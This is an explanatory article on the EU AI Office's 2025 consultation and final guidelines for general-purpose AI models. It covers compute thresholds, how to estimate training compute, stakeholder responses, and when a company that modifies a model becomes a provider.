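# The EU AI Office's April 2025 consultation on guidelines for general-purpose AI models

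## What was the consultation, and why was it held?

From 22 April to 22 May 2025, the European Commission asked companies, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities how it should interpret the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products; the large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the companies offering such models, ran the consultation. It published a working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, with provisional answers to its own questions, and invited comments. The Commission published the resulting guidelines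 on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the rules began to apply.

### What the Act requires of model providers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model is a component that becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Chapter III contains the duties for high-risk systems, and Chapter V contains the duties for general-purpose models. The two sets of duties are independent, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, so a company that develops a model and also builds an AI agent on it may have to meet both.

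The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the reason for regulating models as well as the systems people use. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's language model, for example, has legal duties for that tool, and it cannot meet them without a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The model's provider has much of that knowledge. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

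*Article 53*, the European Commission's page with the official wording, lists four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. It must give a second set of information to companies that want to build the model into their systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how it will find and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

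Extra duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could therefore do harm across the EU market, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission, which now describes this threshold as under review, can also designate individual models as having systemic risk.

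The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. *Article 55* adds substantive duties to those in Articles 53 and 54. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

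### Training compute

Much of the consultation concerned floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations with decimal numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

Nobody counts them one by one. For large language models of the usual design there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

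The AI Office worked through an example with a real but unnamed model of 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 1.1 billion × 3 trillion, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Training took 35,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 56% utilisation, which gives a similar total of about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes roughly five hundred times as much compute.

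This number appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and before training has finished. But the AI Office itself called it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

### What the Act left open

Most of these duties depend on terms that the Act defines only generally, with the 10^25 figure as an exception. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", without specifying how wide the range must be. Recital 98 gives partial guidance, stating that a model with at least a billion parameters should qualify if its developer trained it on "a large amount of data" using a method called self-supervision. The AI Office noted that the recital does not specify how much data is a large amount.

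The Act also left unclear who counts as a provider. Under Recital 97, a company can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it (training it a little further, often for a particular use), and could then become a provider with duties of its own. But the Act doesn't specify how much change makes a model new, and many companies fine-tune models. The meaning of "placing on the market" was unclear too, because a model can reach users by download, through a remote connection, inside an app or as part of the developer's own product.

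*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how gaps of this kind leave it unclear what separates a model from general-purpose software, where a system with several components ends, and who bears the provider's duties in a complicated deployment. The guidelines probably did not close all of these gaps, since the paper still treats them as current in March 2026, eight months after the guidelines came out.

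The problem was pressing because the duties for model providers would apply from 2 August 2025, 102 days after the consultation opened, with fines possible a year later. Article 96(1) of the Act also obliges the Commission to write guidelines on how to put the Act into practice.

### How the consultation worked

The working document ran to twenty pages and covered seven topics:

- what a general-purpose AI model is
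- who its provider is, and when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider
- what counts as placing a model on the market, and when the open-source exemptions apply
- how to estimate the compute used to train or modify a model
- transitional rules, including those for models already on the market
- the effects of signing a code of practice
- supervision and enforcement

The AI Office set out what it called its preliminary approach to each topic, in some places with specific numbers and worked examples. Respondents could therefore challenge concrete proposals, and readers can now compare the April text with the July text point by point.

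People replied through an online survey, which closed at noon on 22 May. The AI Office called the consultation "targeted", but it was open to anyone with relevant expertise. The Office especially wanted to hear from providers of general-purpose models, downstream providers (companies that build those models into AI systems), civil society, academics, other independent experts and public authorities.

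In the working document, the AI Office optimistically expected to publish the guidelines "in May or June 2025". Publication in May would have left at most nine days to read the replies and revise the text. In its launch announcement the same day, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission more cautiously promised only to publish them "ahead of August 2025". The Commission published the guidelines before August, but two and a half weeks after the end of June.

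The published guidelines have four main topics, compared with seven in the working document. The Commission moved the instructions for estimating compute into an annex, gave the open-source exemptions their own section, and grouped the transitional rules, the code of practice and enforcement together.

### Guidelines, Code of Practice and legal force

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was being drafted separately while the consultation was running. The guidelines cover who has duties under the Act and when those duties arise, while the Code is a voluntary document with specific measures that providers can use to show they are meeting them. A company would use the guidelines to find out whether it is the provider of a general-purpose model. If it is, it could then consult the Code to see what a satisfactory copyright policy or risk assessment might contain. Independent experts drafted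 the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received it on 10 July 2025, eight days before the guidelines came out. A third document, a template from the AI Office, covers the public summary of training content.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding on providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because the Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A provider may follow its own interpretation, but it can then expect a dispute with the Commission and perhaps a court case. I would guess that most companies will therefore treat the guidelines as law in practice.

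The guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability. The Commission has said it will still assess each case on its specifics and may amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, new technology or rulings of the Court.

The date of the guidelines' formal adoption is unclear. According to the title page, the Commission approved "the content of the draft Communication" on 18 July 2025. The Commission commonly uses this step when a text is ready in one language, and adopts the text formally once the translations exist. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers all 24 official languages but gives no date of formal adoption. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on guidelines on general-purpose AI models*, an entry in an independent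 tracker of digital regulation, lists the guidelines as adopted on 18 July 2025 and shows no later step. The date matters little to providers, since the guidelines would not bind them even if formally adopted.

### Who replied

Little is public about the respondents as a group. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a news item published with the guidelines, mentions input from "hundreds of stakeholders". That is the only official figure available. The Commission's pages on the guidelines contain no exact count, breakdown by type or country, summary report or collection of the replies.

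The Commission disclosed more about the responses to two related consultations. It reported almost 430 submissions to its 2024 consultation on the Code of Practice and nearly 400 replies to another on prohibited AI practices and the definition of an AI system. It also paid for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to analyse the replies to all 88 questions in the latter. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) begins with a detailed account of who responded.

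Industry bodies, providers of AI systems and companies using such systems made up 47.2% of the respondents. Civil society organisations accounted for 14.1%, academics for 10.7%, public authorities for about 8% and citizens for 5.74%. About 84% of respondents were based in the EU. Germany (72 replies), Belgium (58) and France (39) sent the most, and 25 replies came from the United States. CEPS concluded that the consultation might not fully represent the people AI systems affect most.

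Industry's share may well have been at least as large in the consultation on general-purpose models, where the subject was narrower and more technical, but there is no published figure to check this against. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an argument in one company's submission was widely shared, or whether the submissions that respondents published themselves are typical of the rest.

### Other influences on the final text

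The drafters had feedback from member states as well as the survey replies. On 30 June 2025, 39 days after the survey closed, the Commission presented an earlier version of the guidelines to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. The Commission says the final text incorporates the feedback that member states gave through the Board.

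The Commission also drew on a pool of experts at its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The centre set up the pool to advise the AI Office on which models count as general-purpose and which pose systemic risk, two of the central questions in the guidelines. The Commission also mentions "other experts" without naming them. The centre's work had begun before the public replied, since the April working document already described it as providing scientific evidence for the guidelines. A change between April and July could therefore have come from the public replies, the member states, the experts or the Commission itself, even if a respondent had asked for it.

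## When does a model count as general-purpose?

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed to judge whether a model was general-purpose mainly by the amount of compute used to train it. The Office would presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. Below that figure it would presume the opposite. Evidence could rebut either presumption. In July the Commission raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, and changed the kinds of output that count. It also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion", which suggests that a model is general-purpose but does not settle the question.

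### The April test

The AI Office chose compute as its criterion largely by ruling out the alternatives. It didn't think anyone could precisely list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure ability more directly than compute does, but the Office judged them "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It also wanted a criterion that a small company could easily apply to its own models.

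That left recital 98, which mentions a billion parameters and an unspecified amount of data. A single compute figure could cover both because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data.

To choose the figure, the Office looked at the compute used to train four existing models, most with about a billion parameters. The first was the 1.1-billion-parameter language model from the earlier worked example. Its training compute was 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP by the hardware method. The hardware estimate was partly extrapolated, because the developer had reported chip-hours for only a tenth of the training tokens and the Office multiplied by ten.

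The other three models were further from the proposed threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, and an image generator with 1 billion took 1.2 × 10^23. The highest figure is forty times the lowest, so the threshold was a round number within a wide range.

The Office gave examples of models whose providers might rebut the presumption: one that only transcribes speech, one that only sharpens images and one trained only on code. It also described a model trained only on speech, to which the presumption did not apply because it generated neither text nor images. That model should still count as general-purpose if benchmarks showed it could do about as much as a general-purpose text model. Benchmarks could therefore be used as evidence, although they were too immature to be the basis of the rule.

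### Objections to compute

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for enterprise software companies, objected to using a numerical threshold at all. BSA (2025) called the figure "in essence, an arbitrary threshold" and pointed out that the AI Office expected to update it. It argued that companies, especially small ones, would struggle to plan investments around a number that kept changing. BSA proposed a qualitative test instead, for example whether a model's core capabilities could pose the significant risks the Act is meant to address.

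It is fair to object to a threshold that keeps changing, but a qualitative test based on risk has problems too. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform and doesn't mention risk. The Act introduces risk later, when it singles out models with systemic risk. A qualitative test would probably also be harder to plan around than a number, even one that changes every year or two.

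FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute that provides information services to scientists, objected in more detail. In its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), it answered "No" both to compute as the best available metric and to 10^22 as the threshold. One argument concerned distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a small one. The small model can become very capable while its own training uses little compute, and the AI Office hadn't made clear whether the large model's training should count too. A similar question arises when developers train on web pages generated by other models. FIZ Karlsruhe also expected providers to optimise their models to stay just below the threshold.

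The institute's first example of a capable model that could fall below the threshold was weaker. It cited OpenAI's o4-mini, which reputedly has about 8 billion parameters. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model of that size passes 10^22 FLOP after about 210 billion training tokens. The AI Office's 1.1-billion-parameter example was trained on fourteen times as many tokens, so o4-mini would almost certainly have been covered.

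FIZ Karlsruhe offered three alternatives. Providers could assess the risks of their own models, much as companies do under data protection law. The AI Office could combine several benchmarks, which developers already trust enough to use in advertising and don't want to score badly on. If compute had to be used, the AI Office could set two thresholds. Models below the lower one would never count as general-purpose, models above the upper one always would, and those in between would be assessed case by case.

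Other respondents were less hostile. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks and other financial firms, also answered "No" when asked whether compute is the best metric. But in *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025), it accepted 10^22 as reasonable for now. It also wanted the test to consider the range of tasks and the types of input a model can handle, and warned that many providers don't disclose their compute.

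Microsoft defended compute as a temporary solution. Its paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* quotes and answers the survey's first question, so the paper probably resembles what the company told the Commission. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to a German lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

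Microsoft considered direct tests of capability the best metric in principle, but it agreed with the AI Office that benchmarks could not yet give legal certainty, because models quickly reach top scores and new tests keep replacing old ones. It thought compute was a better metric than the amount of training data or the money invested. It asked for an optional capability test alongside the threshold, and for freedom in how companies estimate their compute.

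Heim and Koessler (2024) had already argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with both capabilities and risks.

### The July test

Under the final guidelines, a model meets the criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The European Commission explained the higher figure in a footnote, saying that several of the April reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

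The new list has eight models:

| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 3.8 billion parameters | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Image generation, 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 10^23 |
| Language, 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Language, 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
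| Language, 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The first two were already on the April list, though the image generator's compute figure fell slightly because the Commission now assumed that its chips ran at 50% of peak speed, down from 56%. The Commission dropped the other two April models and added six, all above 10^23 FLOP. The 1-billion-parameter language model on the July list took more than 200 times as much compute as the one on the April list.

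The effect of changing the presumption to an indicative criterion is less clear. A presumption requires someone to produce evidence against it. The July text has no such rule, and the Act's definition decides whether a model is general-purpose. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, while a model that misses the criterion still qualifies if it "exceptionally" has generality. The word "exceptionally" suggests that a provider who disputes the classification indicated by the criterion will still have to argue against it. At least one law firm saw little difference, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) described models above 10^23 FLOP as "presumptively" general-purpose.

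The Commission also revised the examples. Speech now counts as language, because models that produce speech, like text models, can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Models that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images well remain out of scope, however much compute went into them. The Commission added more examples of such models, including ones that read text aloud, repair damaged images or generate music. Models for chess or weather forecasting don't meet the criterion in the first place, because they produce none of the listed outputs.

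The reasoning for the image examples doesn't quite fit the July criterion, which requires a model to generate images from text. The Commission says a model that sharpens images meets the criterion because it "can generate images". That was enough in April but isn't in July, although the result is the same either way.

In April, the AI Office gave a code-only model as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose. It has since removed this example, and a footnote now states that "text" includes code, so a large coding model meets the criterion. Its provider could still argue that coding is a narrow set of tasks, but without an official example to cite.

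### What counts as training compute

Microsoft had complained that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) confirms this and identifies only two earlier sets of open guidelines, the Commission's draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

In April the AI Office described the two formulas and presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines allow any method, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions.

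The looser margin was a sensible correction. Even the Office's own worked example produced two answers 6% apart, and that was a good match. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), by four members of the Joint Research Centre's expert pool, compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The average gap is therefore wider than even the new margin.

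Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which would typically be within about 20% of either. The Commission did not adopt this, so a provider close to a threshold has some room to pick the method that gives the lower figure.

The final guidelines also restrict the 6 × P × D shortcut to some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the April version accounted for this by counting only the parameters in use.

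"Training compute" now has two meanings. For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The detailed rules on synthetic data (training data generated by the same model or another one) concern the cumulative count. A provider must include the compute used to generate such data unless the data are publicly accessible. This applies even to data the provider rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. A failed experiment whose results the developer discards doesn't count, because it only taught the researchers something. Safety testing and exploratory research are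 also excluded.

A provider that distills a larger model need not count the compute used to train that model. The compute used to generate the larger model's outputs would still seem to count if those outputs are private training data. But a developer that combines the weights of existing models, or starts from them, must also count the compute used to train those models.

These rules settle several of the respondents' questions, though not always in their favour. FIZ Karlsruhe asked about distillation and machine-written web pages, and providers can now leave out the compute used to train the larger model and to generate the public pages. Microsoft wanted to leave out all compute for synthetic data, because it considered it infeasible to trace which generated data ended up in the final training set. The rules allow this for the 10^23 test, because generating data doesn't directly update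 the parameters, but not for the 10^25 threshold.

### Does the new test work better?

The higher threshold probably matters for companies with small models. By the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model with a billion parameters used to reach the threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and now reaches it after about 17 trillion. Many academic and hobby projects will fall well below that. Providers of narrow models also have more examples to cite.

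The figure still fits recital 98 rather badly. The 3.8-billion-parameter model on the Commission's own list does not meet the criterion, although it has nearly four times the recital's minimum number of parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which most people would call a large amount of data. The 600-million-parameter model is below the recital's minimum but meets the criterion, because its developer used eleven times as much data as the larger model's developer did.

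BSA's worry about instability has also proved justified, since the threshold rose tenfold before it took effect. More changes seem likely, because the Commission justified 10^23 as typical for billion-parameter models "as of the time of writing". If developers keep training small models on more data, the same reasoning would justify a higher threshold. But Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. A threshold that follows industry practice could therefore become a less accurate indicator of generality.

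Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy for a model's capabilities before release. But they recommend compute thresholds specifically for finding the ten to twenty most advanced models, while the 10^23 threshold is meant to separate small general-purpose models from models that aren't general-purpose.

The cited evidence on small models is mixed. In one experiment, extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. This suggests that compute is a poor measure of any single skill. However, small models seem to be less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and by one recent estimate, reasoning improves more broadly at about 1.6 billion parameters. Because the Act's definition is about breadth, this gives some support to a threshold close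 to the one in recital 98.

Another group from the same expert pool, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), tried to measure generality directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* proposes testing models in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in each area is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Each level is meant to have questions that only a tenth as many people can answer as at the level below. The framework averages the four scores.

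Scores generally rose with training compute, but models of similar size sometimes scored very differently. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B averaged 1.61, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 averaged 2.85. The distilled model also beat OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 2.30. These results support FIZ Karlsruhe's concern about distillation. The July guidelines allow the Commission to treat a capable model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, but they don't specify how capable it must be, so its provider has to guess whether the model qualifies.

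A direct test would also need a pass mark, which is hard to choose. Burden and colleagues did not set one, but suggested that 4.0 would match most people's idea of a general-purpose model. GPT-4o, which they name as an example of such a model, averages 3.90 on their figures and would narrowly fail. Llama 3.1 405B would also fail, at 3.73, although Erben and colleagues put its pre-training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. Both would pass if the mark were 3.5, but so would a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters.

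The Joint Research Centre (2025) released both studies in October, three months after the guidelines, though the expert pool had finished its work in June. So far the Commission has said only, in a footnote, that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

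## Who is responsible when a model is modified?

Under the final guidelines, a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In April, the AI Office had proposed fixed compute thresholds, which modifiers would have reached with much less training. The Commission also simplified the rule for providers that change their own models, so that the result counts as the same model whatever they do after the main training run.

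### When a provider changes its own model

Developers usually give a language model its general abilities in a large pre-training run, then fine-tune it, sometimes many times after release. The Act requires documentation and risk assessment for each model, so a provider needs to know when an update counts as a new model.

The AI Office's working document distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". A new large pre-training run would always produce a distinct model. Later changes would do so only if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties (a third of the proposed general-purpose threshold of 10^22) or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties (a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25). Smaller changes would produce only a new version of the same model.

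Under the 6 × P × D formula, the provider of a 70-billion-parameter model would have reached the lower figure after about 7 billion tokens of further training, so fairly routine updates could have counted as distinct models.

In July the European Commission dropped the distinction. A model's lifecycle now begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf. The Commission explained that techniques such as merging the weights (learned parameters) of several models make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

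This means providers keep fewer separate documents. The April text required separate technical documents and a separate training summary for each distinct model, with updates for new versions. Now the provider keeps one set of documents up to date throughout the model's life, and the AI Office's template determines when the training summary needs updating.

The April consultation would have required a separate risk assessment for each distinct model with systemic risk, at suitable milestones, and a new version might have needed another. The final text instead requires continuous assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers can no longer argue that an update is too small to matter, but the final text also drops the compute threshold that would have automatically triggered a separate assessment.

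The provider must also keep counting the compute used to train its model, and notify the Commission if later training takes the total above 10^25 FLOP.

### When another company changes the model

A downstream modifier is a company that changes a model without acting for the original provider. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Both texts draw on this guidance and conclude that only some modifications should make the modifier a provider.

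The AI Office proposed three tests in April, for modifiers that place the modified model on the market:

- The modifier would have the ordinary duties if its modification took more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
- It would have the systemic-risk duties if the original model already had systemic risk and the modification took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- It would also have the systemic-risk duties if the original did not have systemic risk but the original training and the modification together took more than 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

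All three were rebuttable presumptions or close to it. The July text instead has one indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. That criterion is a guide to the broader test of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the fixed figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP, based on the new general-purpose figure, for any other model.

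Some published accounts miss the change from fixed figures to a ratio. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the April test as a third of the original model's compute and treats the threshold as unchanged. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg, misdescribes the April test in the same way. The mistake is easy to make because the working document refers to "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model". This means a third of the threshold the model had to pass, as the figures of 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 confirm.

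### Three worked cases

The table applies the compute tests in both texts to three invented cases.

| Case | Original (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | April: is the modifier a provider? | July: is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^24 | 5 × 10^21 | Yes, ordinary duties | No |
| B, original's compute known | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, including systemic-risk duties | No |
| B, original's compute unknown | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, including systemic-risk duties | Yes, including systemic-risk duties |
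| C, original's compute known | 9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes, including systemic-risk duties | No |

In case A, the modification took only 0.5% of the original model's compute and would have to be about 67 times larger to reach a third. The modifier would also have stayed below the limit if the Commission had kept a fixed threshold but based it on the new general-purpose figure of 10^23, which would have set the limit at about 3.3 × 10^22. The switch to a ratio is therefore not the only reason for the different result.

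In case B, a third of the original's compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the 5 × 10^24 the modifier used. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 and the modifier exceeds it. To avoid this, it only has to establish that the original took at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because a third of that is 5 × 10^24.

For any model above the relevant threshold, the fixed figure is stricter than the ratio, so not knowing the original model's compute can only disadvantage the modifier. Under the April proposal, not knowing could help, because the rule on combined compute didn't apply to a modifier with a good reason for not knowing.

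In Case C, the most troubling, the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the modification brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. In April the AI Office wanted the modifier to take on the systemic-risk duties here, because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk. Under the July guidelines, the modification used only a sixth of the original model's compute, so the modifier isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider has no systemic-risk duties either, because its own model was below the threshold.

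The final guidelines don't discuss this situation. But the two texts seem to imply that, without the rule on combined compute, a model can pass the Act's systemic-risk threshold while no one is clearly required to assess its systemic risks. If the original provider had done the same extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

The Commission could get around this by arguing that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider despite the one-third criterion. If the modifier counted as a provider for any reason, its model would be above 10^25, because a model's cumulative total includes the compute used to produce any reused weights. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk, but it would still have to decide which company was the provider.

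Hacker and Holweg supported the April rule because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines give no reason for dropping it.

Several companies modifying a model in turn could change it even more. If three companies each add 30% to the compute behind the model they receive, the total more than doubles. The guidelines don't specify whether the second company should compare its work with the original model or with the version it received. If each company uses the version it received, none of them adds more than a third.

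### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own changes. Its documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. These limits come from recital 109 of the Act and are the same in both texts.

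If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the other systemic-risk duties. The working document required a new risk assessment of the modified model, using the available information about the original. The final guidelines omit that instruction, but a modifier could hardly assess the risks of its changes without testing the model as a whole.

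A modifier that doesn't become a provider has none of these duties, which can leave the original provider short of information. The original provider's systemic-risk duties are ongoing, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell that provider about their changes, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report fine-tuning promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. Such contracts will work better for models licensed to known customers than for models anyone can download.

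Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the final guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A different company that significantly changes such a model seems to have had duties for its modification from 2 August 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, written before the guidelines came out, had urged the Commission to give modified versions the same extra time, arguing that people could otherwise sue the modifier while the original provider was still protected.

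### Fine-tuning through an API

Many companies fine-tune models without having a copy of them. They send training data to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model.

It is then unclear which of the two companies has modified the model. A new footnote in the European Commission's final text leaves this to case-by-case assessment but mentions control over the weights as a potentially important factor.

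If a customer fine-tunes a model but the provider keeps control of the weights, the provider may count as having modified its own model. The customer would then not be a provider, however much compute the fine-tuning used, and the provider would have to cover the customised model in its documentation and any systemic-risk assessment. If the customer downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines, the customer is much more likely to count as the modifier, even if the data is identical.

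It makes practical sense to consider who controls the weights, because that party can test, correct or withdraw the modified model. But when the provider controls them, the customer still chooses the training data, and the provider may know little about what the customer wants the model to do.

### What industry asked for

Both trade associations wanted fewer downstream companies to count as providers. BSA proposed that a company that modifies a model should count as a provider only if it significantly increases the model's core capabilities and the risks that come with them. For example, BSA thought a company that adapts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model with broad, public-facing capabilities.

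The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) wanted the Commission to treat fine-tuning as a normal part of using a model, so that a bank adapting a large model for a narrow task would not become a provider. It wanted an exception only for changes that significantly expand the range of tasks a model can perform or the kinds of input and output it supports. Yet it answered "Yes" when asked whether compute was the best metric for the amount of modification, but "No" to a similar question about generality.

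The July test is closer to these requests than the April one because it depends on a significant change in the model, but it is broader than either association wanted. BSA asked for a test based on increases in both capabilities and risks, whereas under the final text a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is enough.

The final guidelines make AFME's complaint about undisclosed compute more pressing for modifiers. Under the April test for the ordinary duties, a modifier needed to know only how much compute it had used itself. It now also needs to know, or at least estimate, how much compute went into the original model.

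### Does a third make sense?

The Commission's main argument for a ratio is that it treats large and small models equally. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 × 10^21 for one with 100 billion. Under April's fixed threshold, only the modifier of the larger model would have become a provider, although both used the same amount of data. With a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier that trains the whole model reaches the limit when it uses a third as many tokens as the original developer.

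This argument is sound with respect to model size, but the result still depends on how much data the original developer used. On the Commission's July list, a modifier would reach the limit after about 1.1 trillion tokens for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, but only after 12 trillion for one with 600 million, because the original developer trained the smaller model on 36 trillion.

It is also unclear why the fraction should be a third. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

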